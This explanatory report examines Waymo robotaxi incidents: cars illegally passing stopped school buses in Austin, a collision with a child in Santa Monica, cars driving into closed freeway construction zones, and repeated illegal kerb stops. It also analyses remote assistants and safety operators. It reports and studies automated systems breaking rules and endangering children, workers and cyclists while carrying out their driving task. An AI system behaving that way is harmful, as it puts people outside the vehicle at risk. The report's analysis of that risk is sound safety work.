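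Waymo's refusal to pause became harder to defend after 1 December, when a camera recorded another violation even though every car had the fix. Sneed said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the changes had not resolved the problem. On 19 December a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, when the district again asked for a pause. Waymo kept operating, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). The company was able to suspend service, and had done so briefly in San Francisco in December after a power cut left its cars stopped in the road.

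Amy Witherite, a lawyer quoted by School Bus Fleet, argued that a human driver who broke the law 20 times around school buses would lose their licence immediately. The comparison is unfair in one way, because if an ordinary driver covers 250 miles a week, Waymo's two million weekly miles equal those of 8,000 drivers, some of whom would also commit violations. Unlike those drivers, though, Waymo's cars can all share the same fault. Once Waymo knew that its software could drive past a stopped bus, it knew that any car running that software might do the same. That is a good reason to hold a fleet to a stricter standard than one careless motorist.

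Neither side was well placed to decide alone whether the fleet should run. The district represents its pupils, but it had no access to the fleet's records and no particular duty to Waymo's passengers. Waymo had the records but also a financial interest in continuing. Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology regulation at the Brookings Institution, told Blad that federal law covers vehicle safety and leaves the conduct of drivers, including computerised ones, to state legislatures. In practice, the company therefore made the decision. A safety operator in each car might have prevented many of the violations by braking, but could not have made that decision for the fleet.

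### Violations after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query replaces the investigation that began with the Atlanta video. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The query is not a finding against the company, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) points out, and the total number of incidents is not public.

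All 19 violations in Austin's letter happened before the last car was updated. If NHTSA counted all 19, "most" means that at least 20 others came afterwards. Austin had recorded only five of those by mid-January, so the rest happened later or in other cities.

A larger number of incidents after the fix does not necessarily mean a higher risk, because that period was several times longer than the part of the school year before it. The useful figure would be violations per stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped bus. Peña has said publicly only that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week.

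Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But violations do not always lead to citations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how a contractor's staff in Austin review the camera footage and send apparent offences to the district's police, who decide whether to post a citation to the vehicle's owner. A car that illegally passes a bus that has no camera will usually go unpunished, and the first case that Waymo linked to the fault brought no citation.

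In Austin, though, all 519 buses have cameras. Excluding the summer holiday, about 20 school weeks passed between March and the query, so at the old rate of 1.5 violations a week the cameras would have caught about 30. If Waymo ran a normal service in those months, the absence of citations is good evidence that its cars now behave much better around Austin's buses. It is quite possible that the November 2025 fix was inadequate and that later changes have largely worked.

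The record therefore supports the claim that software can learn to obey a plain rule, but it gives less reason to trust a company's word that its software already does. In early December 2025 the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. Such a test could easily miss the problem, because if a car fails at one stopped bus in every thousand, 100 practice approaches have about a one in ten chance of producing at least one failure. To check a fix before children depend on it, outsiders would need the fleet's records or a very large number of simulated encounters.

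Even this rule may need an exception. Suppose a bus breaks down with its stop arm stuck out, the children have all left on foot, and the bus driver is waving traffic past. A car that waits for the bus to move might be there for hours. A person is useful here if they can see the whole scene, and such cases are rare enough that requiring the car to wait for an answer would cause little delay overall. NHTSA asked Waymo when a car may pass a stopped bus and what criteria the automated driving system or a remote assistant uses to decide.

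The other federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. It opened its own investigation of the Austin cases in January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### The crash in Santa Monica

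At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane.

A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the street between it and the large Chevrolet Suburban ahead. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to hospital. A remote assistant in Michigan rang the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

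NHTSA first said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later said, based on video, that the SUV was in the queue. This affects what a driver should have expected, since parents often let children out of cars queuing at a school gate. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby.

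The car broke no obvious speed rule at the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph. A 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the crash as evidence of the technology's value. The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the comparison is right, the car may have spared her a serious injury.

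### An attentive driver at the same speed

The human in Waymo's comparison is a simulation called a reference driver. Researchers reconstruct a conflict from recordings and put the simulated driver in the car's place, at the same speed. Once the hazard comes into view, the simulated driver brakes after a delay based on studies of real people. The result shows whether that driver would have hit anything, and at what speed. Waymo's researchers have published a model of this kind called NIEON, which represents a sober, alert driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, a standard that many drivers on a school run don't meet.

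Waymo's three speeds allow a rough check of the claim. If the car and the human both start at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph and the human needs 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human must therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. That is a modest advantage for a computer that monitors the road constantly, so Waymo does not seem to have modelled an implausibly slow human. The Autopian, a motoring site, also thought that a human would probably have hit the girl.

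The objection is that starting the human at 17 mph assumes a good driver would have been going as fast as the car. A careful parent who saw a queue outside a school at half past eight might have been doing 10 mph. Comparing the car with the reference driver can show how well it reacted once the girl appeared, but not whether it should have been going more slowly before then. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

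The car could have stopped in time if it had kept to the lower limit for another 12 metres and still been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A car doing 15 mph would therefore have stopped before it reached her, whatever the reaction time and however hard the brakes worked, as long as these and the distance at which she appeared were the same at both speeds.

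Waymo's simulated attentive driver would have had to go even slower to stop in time. If the car took 0.5 seconds to begin braking and the human took 0.8, the human would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. Researchers could measure whether people drive past that school at 13 mph, which would make a fairer comparison than a simulated driver who must start at the car's speed.

NHTSA opened this investigation on 28 January 2026, and the NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March without naming a probable cause. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, and how they choose their speed there. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. They could show whether the car treated the queue as a reason to slow down.

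### Choosing a speed past stopped cars

As with the taxi behind the van, the stopping distance is the reaction distance plus the braking distance. A driver who wants to be able to stop within the distance they can see must therefore satisfy

vt + v² / 2b = s

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time in seconds, b the braking rate and s the length of clear road in metres. Solving for v gives

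v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bs)

Suppose a child could step out 8 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed is 7.6 metres per second (about 17 mph) with a reaction time of half a second, but only 4.4 metres per second (about 10 mph) with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is realistic for a person who is not expecting trouble. The 8 metres is only an illustration, because the NTSB has not said how far away the girl was when she came into view. The table gives results for shorter and longer views.

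| Clear view | Highest safe speed, 0.5 s reaction | Highest safe speed, 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 11 mph | 5 mph |
| 8 metres | 17 mph | 10 mph |
| 12 metres | 22 mph | 14 mph |

Where a person should drive at 10 mph, a car that reacts in half a second can drive at 17 and stop in the same distance. If the car also drove at 10 mph, it would stop in less than 4 metres, so it could avoid a child who stepped out at half that distance. The faster reaction can therefore give passengers a quicker journey or children a larger margin of safety, and physics does not determine how to divide the benefit. On a 200-metre street, driving at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about 18 seconds to the trip.

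Engineers also have to decide what counts as safe. The calculation assumes that the car must never touch the child. A company that accepted a collision at 10 mph could let its cars drive at 19 mph with the same 8 metres of view.

None of this needs a person in the car when the child appears. A safety operator with a 1.5-second reaction time would have travelled more than 11 metres at 17 mph before braking. The operator could have helped only by slowing the car earlier, on seeing the queue, and engineers can program the software to do the same. A city can help by extending a 15 mph zone, but the zone covers a fixed stretch of road, and some mornings the queue will be longer. A rule that limited cars to a set speed past any line of stopped vehicles near a school at opening time would cover the whole queue.

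## Construction zones and loading areas

A road crew can close a lane or reverse its direction overnight, whereas a school bus's stop arm means the same thing on every street. In loading areas the rules seldom change, but drivers often break them to pick up or drop off passengers and parcels closer to the door.

### Signs, flaggers and workers on foot

Written rules cover much of what drivers must do in a construction zone. In the United States, the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices sets the design of temporary signs, which are mostly orange. Drivers must obey these signs even where they contradict the usual markings.

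The manual also gives a formula for the minimum length of the slanting line of cones that closes a lane. For a lane W feet wide with traffic at S miles per hour, the line should be at least WS²/60 feet long at speeds up to 40 mph, and at least WS feet long at 45 mph or more. Closing a 12-foot lane therefore takes at least 125 feet of cones at 25 mph and 780 feet at 65 mph. A car covers those distances in about 3.4 and 8.2 seconds, so city drivers have less time to move over, although they can also stop much sooner.

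Flaggers, the workers who direct traffic by hand, use standard signals. To stop a driver, an American flagger shows the "stop" side of a paddle and raises the free hand, palm outwards. To let the driver go, the flagger turns the paddle to "slow" and waves.

Software can learn these signals, but a driver must also work out who they are for and whether they still apply. A flagger may be waving at the car behind, and a worker in an orange vest may be waving to a crane operator. A crew may have gone home and left its signs out. A taxi can still enter a street closed to through traffic if its passenger lives there, which most people understand at once but an engineer has to remember to code.

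The written rules protect workers mainly through lower speed limits. They give little guidance on how much room to leave a worker who is directing a digger with their back to traffic and may step backwards. People on foot also look at a driver's face to check that they have been seen. Maus (2026), in *Robotaxis will need to jump through these hoops*, reports that Alon Raab, who sits on a cycling committee in Portland, Oregon, dislikes having no driver to make eye contact with when he meets a robotaxi at a junction. A worker standing beside a line of cones also has no driver's face to check when a robotaxi approaches.

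### Thirteen incidents on freeways

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars failed to follow the written rules for construction zones. They drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into neighbouring lanes that were closed for construction.

Waymo described these 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed on 17 June and amended on 2 July. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a driver. Because of the defect, a car might "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". Waymo said the software might be failing to recognise the zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

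Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger's post from 19 May. The passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police, and that they felt "utterly helpless". Barmann reports that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents.

A safety operator would very probably have done better, since reading a ramp closure sign or staying out of a coned-off lane takes no unusual skill. But the operator would have been correcting an error of perception or priority, which is hardly moral judgement. As in the school bus recall, the company's software could rank two rules in a way its engineers would have rejected if they had seen the result.

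The two causes need different fixes. If a car recognises the cones but ranks them below some other hazard, engineers can change the ranking, but that won't help a car that doesn't recognise the cones. A list of planned closures could have kept the cars off the Phoenix ramps even if they misread every sign. It would have been less useful in the Bay Area unless it showed exactly which lanes the crew had closed.

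After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents happened a month later, and on 19 May, the day after them, the company restricted freeway driving again until it could find and fix the causes. Its safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall a week later.

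Waymo responded more quickly than it had in Austin, where it refused to stop running during school hours. This response was probably cheaper, because the cars could still carry passengers on other roads. The company in effect removed freeways from the operational design domain while it worked on the software. Through engineering oversight, a company can restrict a whole fleet this way in a day, if the people in charge are willing to lose the business.

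Waymo installed the new software between 16 and 29 June. According to the amended filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Barmann reports that freeway service for the public returned only at the end of July, first in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles due to follow within days. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers. The pause in public service lasted about ten weeks.

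With the remedy, the software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority than before relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo improved how it identifies planned construction zones and enabled remote assistants to do more to help a car that has entered one.

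That last change brings in a person only after the car has made its mistake. At 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be deep inside the zone before an assistant looks at the cameras. Slowing down when the software suspects a construction zone gives the assistant more time.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the recall was Waymo's second in just over a month. The previous one covered about 3,800 cars that could drive onto flooded roads with higher speed limits. In both cases, the cars entered roads that would normally have been safe.

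### Temporary instructions on city streets

City roadworks are easier than freeway ones in some ways and harder in others. By the braking figures in the blocked-lane example, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 10 from 20 mph. A driverless taxi that is unsure about some cones on a city street can usually stop and wait for advice, which would be dangerous on a freeway.

A crew repairing a burst water main may have put out four cones and parked a van without notifying anyone. Pedestrians may be walking in the road because the crew has closed the pavement. A list of planned closures won't include this one, and there may be no proper sign for the car to read.

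The same generation of Waymo's automated driving system drives on freeways and in cities, so it might also fail to recognise a construction zone on a city street. But the recall did not cover cars that can't use freeways, and the filing attributes the danger to driving at speed. None of the 13 descriptions mentions a flagger. The freeway incidents are therefore a reason to test the cars around city roadworks, but they don't indicate how the cars would perform there.

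San Francisco's firefighters have more experience directing driverless cars by hand. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes what they do when a car is in their way. They may first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters, who drive it away.

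The city does not report how often hand signals are enough. A firefighter's improvised gesture is also harder to interpret than a flagger's paddle, so the cars may respond better at roadworks. Still, the procedure takes people away from an emergency to do what a driver could have done after a single spoken instruction.

During the power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually continued by itself. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

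That case gives some support to the Boston paramedic who wanted to keep human operators in the cars. One delayed ambulance on an exceptional night does not show how common such delays are, and roadworks seldom stop hundreds of cars at once. But San Francisco could not investigate much further because Waymo had claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state. The city wants regulators to release the number, length and location of such stoppages.

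### The cost of a stop at the kerb

When a taxi stops in a bus stop or cycle lane, or beside a row of parked cars, it helps its passenger but delays or endangers other people. Suppose the nearest legal space is 80 metres past the passenger's door, a walk of about a minute. If the taxi stops at the bus stop outside the door and holds up a bus with 40 people on board for 30 seconds, it saves its passenger a minute but delays the people on the bus by a total of 20 minutes. If it stops in a cycle lane, it may delay a cyclist by only three seconds, but the cyclist has to spend those seconds among moving cars.

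An ordinary taxi driver feels pressure from the passenger but not from the people on the bus, who will never meet the driver again. The driver can weigh these interests but has little reason to do so fairly. A company choosing a rule for its whole fleet has a similar bias, since the passenger is its customer.

Parking tickets are some evidence of how the cars behave. Gizmodo reported that San Francisco ticketed Waymo's cars 589 times in 2024, when the company had about 300 there. The city issued 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

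The fleet grew too, to more than 800 cars across the Bay Area by summer 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Tickets per car still rose, from about two in 2024 to five in 2025 and, at an annual rate, six in 2026. The later fleet figures include cars outside San Francisco, so the increase per car in the city was probably larger. Fleet growth therefore does not explain all of the rise in tickets. Busier cars or stricter enforcement may explain some of the rest.

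About a quarter of the tickets since January 2025 (2,038) were for parking in stands reserved for buses and certain other vehicles, according to Electrek (2026). Others were for double parking, obstructing traffic and blocking cycle lanes. Two addresses near the tourist waterfront, 85 North Point Street and 150 Beach Street, together accounted for 946 tickets.

Stopping illegally at the same address hundreds of times doesn't seem to involve a difficult judgement. Either Waymo's map was wrong or the company found it convenient to let its cars wait there. The Next Web reports a similar pattern in Austin, where 64 of 83 citations involved tow-away zones, and suggests that the whole fleet was repeating one mistake. An engineer could correct it for every car by marking the place as closed on the map.

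Waymo says its cars sometimes park illegally for a short time while waiting for their next customer, and sometimes drop passengers off in commercial loading zones. A waiting car is empty, so it can drive on to a legal space without inconveniencing a passenger, though this adds empty miles. Only the drop-offs involve a conflict between the passenger's interests and everyone else's.

Fines may be too small to change either habit. Waymo's fines totaled $957,008 between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or about $115 a ticket. At the 2026 rate, they come to roughly $2 a day for each car in the Bay Area fleet, which a company could treat as a parking fee. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes.

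Tickets are also a poor measure of drop-offs, because an officer is rarely there for a 30-second stop. The California Public Utilities Commission collects a more useful figure by requiring companies with driverless services to count pick-ups and drop-offs more than 18 inches (46 cm) from the kerb. But a stop two feet from the kerb on an empty street counts the same as one that blocks a cycle lane. To compare the harm, a city would need to know where each stop was, how long it lasted and what it blocked.

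City officials rarely have such information, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), published by NACTO, an association of city transport officials. Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026) includes a Los Angeles resident's complaint that driverless cars stop in traffic lanes and occupy metered spaces without paying, and that no city system records those spaces as occupied. The resident also says the cars can't be ticketed there. San Francisco and Austin have shown that cities can ticket driverless cars, so that part of the problem has a legal remedy.

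### A cyclist and an opening door

A car that stops in a bad place can also cause an injury. The cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo and Alphabet in a San Francisco court (*Complaint for Damages*, 2025). Her lawyers at Bay Area Bicycle Law say she was riding in a marked cycle lane on 7th Street on 16 February 2025 when a passenger in a stopped Waymo car opened a rear door into her path. According to a San Francisco Chronicle report in the AI Incident Database, the collision threw her into a second Waymo car.

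These are one side's allegations, and the accounts differ on where the first car stopped. According to the newspaper, it had pulled into the cycle lane, which would have forced Hanki to go around it. The lawyers describe her passing a stopped car but don't make clear whether it was in the lane or beside it. If it was beside the lane, she would have had room to ride past, but its door would have opened into that space.

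The suit also claims that Waymo's safety system failed. The company's cars have a feature called Safe Exit, which is meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists before they get out. A human driver might have seen Hanki in the mirror and told the passenger to wait, and the passenger might have heeded a person more readily than a recorded warning. But passengers in ordinary taxis also open doors into cyclists, and a driver taking a payment or looking for the next fare may not be watching the mirror.

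Engineers could keep the door locked until an approaching cyclist has passed, instead of only warning the passenger. They would have to ensure that the passenger could still escape from a fire or a threatening person outside. How long to keep the door locked and what overrides the lock are moral choices that a company can make in advance and test with volunteers. It would be simpler to stop where the door doesn't open onto a cycle lane, even if the passenger has to walk further.

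### Portland's proposed limits

Portland has tried to write that preference into its rules before driverless taxis start carrying passengers there. A draft that the Portland Bureau of Transportation (2026) presented in March would forbid companies to pick up or drop off passengers "in a vehicle or bicycle lane". The city could suspend or revoke the permit of a company that did not comply. Under the bureau's *Updates to TRN-14.34 (Automated Vehicles)*, companies would also have to share data on individual trips, which would let officials check where the cars stop.

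The rule is easy to code and enforce, and it protects cyclists and bus passengers without anyone having to judge each stop. But it burdens people who can't walk far. A passenger on crutches, for example, might be going to a clinic on a street where delivery vans have filled every legal space. The same draft requires companies to reasonably accommodate disabled passengers, which might mean stopping briefly in the traffic lane outside the door, but the loading rule forbids that.

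A human driver would see the crutches and probably stop. A driverless taxi could do the same if passengers could register that they need a short walk and the city made an exception for them. The city could also reserve a space outside the clinic, which would help passengers in ordinary taxis too. A remote assistant could decide cases that neither the city nor the company has provided for, since the taxi can drive round the block while it waits.

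Pickar (2026) reports in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that in late July 2026 a city council committee debated limits on where robotaxis load and unload, along with caps on fleet size, fees and data sharing. The committee planned to bring new rules to the full council in the autumn. Members worried that the state legislature would overrule them, as legislatures in more than 16 other states had done to their cities.

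Councillor Sameer Kanal wanted a simpler rule requiring every vehicle to have a human driver. That would do little to prevent bad stopping, because Portland's human taxi drivers also have passengers who want to get out at the door. A limit on where vehicles can load addresses the harm directly, whoever is driving. But without enough legal space nearby, drivers will break the limit or circle the block.

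Cities can provide such space, but it is not always clear whether anyone uses it. San Francisco let some ride-hail services use seven loading bays on Market Street, which is otherwise closed to most private cars. Streetsblog SF (2025) reports that city staff found these services made fewer than seven stops a day on the whole corridor, too few to show whether the bays worked. Minutes from the City of Berkeley (2026) describe a proposal to offer companies better access to kerb space and loading zones if they sign a voluntary agreement with the city. The proposal relies on an incentive because the state, not the city, authorises the service.

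### Clear rules for exceptional situations

A person in the driver's seat has a clearer advantage at roadworks than at the kerb. They can see an improvised closure that no map shows and use the rest of the scene to understand a worker's gesture. Kerb rules are mostly fixed and a map can include them, so the main issue there is whether the company chooses to follow them. Portland also wants companies to use its data on work zones. Data on planned closures should prevent mistakes like those on the Phoenix ramps, but it would not help a car interpret a flagger.

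In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion article for Streetsblog USA, Tsipursky (2026) argues that regulators should require rules even for exceptional cases, such as a construction worker sending traffic round an obstruction. Tsipursky accepts that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but points out that crash statistics leave out blocked cycle lanes and obstructed emergency crews. A car can therefore be safer on average and still handle unusual street conditions badly.

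The proposal builds on federal performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on these standards. Manufacturers would identify conditions in which normal driving rules might conflict with temporary instructions or with the safety of people outside the car. They would then demonstrate what the car does in each condition, including when the software's confidence drops. Regulators would need evidence that the car recognises situations outside its normal rules, falls back on a safe action, and lets authorised people intervene, but they would not have to read the code.

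Tsipursky would also limit what remote assistants can do. Regulators would know which actions an assistant may authorise, how the company records them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. The public would get a plain-language "safety contract" describing how the cars behave around roadworks, blocked lanes, cyclists and emergency crews. Portland's draft rule on loading could be part of such a contract.

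This approach sensibly combines engineering rules with a person for the remaining cases, and it would make a company's choices public before they hurt anyone. Like remote assistance, though, it depends on the car detecting that something is unusual, and the cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs without recognising them. A manufacturer that chooses its own list of difficult conditions may also leave out the ones its software cannot detect. Regulators could reduce both problems by setting up roadworks on a test track without telling the company the layout, including some with missing signs or a flagger who contradicts the traffic light.

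They would also have to define who counts as authorised to direct traffic. Anyone can buy an orange vest, and human drivers don't check a flagger's credentials. A car could obey a stop signal from almost anyone, since a false one usually causes only a short delay. A false signal to go can send the car into oncoming traffic, so before crossing a solid line on a stranger's wave, it could require a clear view of the lane and either a paddle, a marked work vehicle or a remote assistant's agreement.

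## Whether human drivers and overseers do better

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin when an oncoming school bus stopped to pick up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, according to the NTSB. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right before the answer came. The assistant replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and none hit anyone.

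### What each side can claim from Austin

Anyone who argues for a human driver in the car has to explain why five human drivers at the scene also passed the school bus, despite having a full view of it. However, the bus's cameras recorded a single minute that may not be typical, and drivers who stop for school buses every morning don't appear in investigations. The last driver may also have taken the Waymo car's departure as a sign that it was all right to go.

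The software did better than the drivers at first, because it stopped without help. The car sent its question because the software could not determine whether it was facing an active school bus. A fixed rule to stay stopped beside a stop arm would therefore have kept it there only if the rule covered anything that might be an active school bus. The car was empty, so waiting would have delayed only the traffic behind it.

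The case counts most against the middle view. The car detected its own uncertainty, stopped safely and consulted a person, as that view requires, but the person got a simple fact wrong. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. But they would be looking at the same images, so they would often make the same mistake.

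The NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. Two days after the incident, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The federal recall query described in Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) could show how many of the later violations began with a wrong answer from a person.

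Senator Markey is concerned about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. His office announced that he would introduce a bill with standards for where assistants work and what qualifications they have (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It also wonders whether the assistant in the Austin case had an American driving licence. That assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the wrong answer is no evidence against overseas staff. It also doesn't show that they do as well as staff in the United States. Waymo could settle that by publishing error rates for each site.

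### A quarter of a second each way

Distance also adds delay, because camera images take time to reach the assistant and the answer takes time to return. Senator Edward J. Markey's office obtained these figures for the delay in one direction, in milliseconds:

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not stated |
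| Nuro | 200 | Not stated |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not stated |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for remote assistance.

The two differ because a remote driver has to keep correcting the car's movement. A delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds half a second to the driver's reaction time, during which a car at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres. The driver may also steer too far, because the effect of each correction shows up late on the screen. Tesla's limit of 10 mph for remote driving reduces the problem, since the car then travels only about 45 centimetres during each tenth of a second of delay.

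A stopped car doesn't move while it waits for advice, so half a second of connection delay makes little difference. The human assistant's thinking time matters more. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 35 centimetres in a quarter of a second, but 14 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might spend studying the scene. Even with a fast connection, the car therefore has to check the street again before it acts on the answer.

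Delay is also unlikely to explain the mistake in Austin. The stop arms were still out when the Waymo car drove past, so even an image a fraction of a second old would have shown them extended.

### Watching a car that rarely makes mistakes

A safety operator in the car can intervene without network delay and without relying on the car to request help. But the operator has to stay alert through hours in which nothing goes wrong.

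The best-known failure happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

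In its 2019 final report, the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. A safety operator can therefore be held responsible for a crash that began with software they did not help design.

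One distracted employee doesn't prove that every overseer would fail, but experiments with more careful people have found similar problems. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had volunteers watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect.

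Keeping drivers' eyes on the road is not enough to prevent this. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people test cars that drove very reliably but needed supervision. After half an hour on a test track, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. They saw it but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

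Drivers also need time to take over from automation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to do so without an emergency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies, found that people took over faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a device.

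These volunteers were mostly ordinary drivers. Trained operators who expect faults should do better, and a company can shorten their shifts, put two people in the car or monitor their gaze. But the job gets harder as the software improves. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, an operator who covered 100 miles a day, 250 days a year, would see such a crash about once every 31 years on average. The car would make smaller mistakes more often, but the operator would still spend nearly all the time watching it drive properly.

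In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, describes the same difficulty in private cars with partial automation. It warns that the monotony of supervising these systems can make drivers less attentive and that many drivers trust the systems too much.

The experiments are therefore a strong argument against relying on an operator to catch a sudden error, but a weaker one against having someone on board for situations that allow more time. If a van has been stopped outside a school for two minutes, an operator who has been daydreaming still has time to look up, study the street and decide whether to go round it.

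### Crashes with a safety operator on board

Crash reports might show whether operators help in practice. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, with or without a person on board. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, examined the reports up to the end of 2024. Many described trivial contact, such as a gate arm touching a car. The researchers read each account and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of the crashes to the police.

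A driver was on board in 53 of these crashes. The automated car hit the other party in four of them and was probably or possibly the main contributor in four, or about 8%. In the 105 crashes with nobody in the driver's seat, it hit the other party in 17 and was probably or possibly the main contributor in 19, or about 18%. The reports left one case unclear.

The difference is consistent with operators preventing some crashes their cars would otherwise have caused. But with so few crashes it could be chance, and the two groups also differ in company and software. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, accounts for 41 of the driverless crashes and had a worse record than Waymo.

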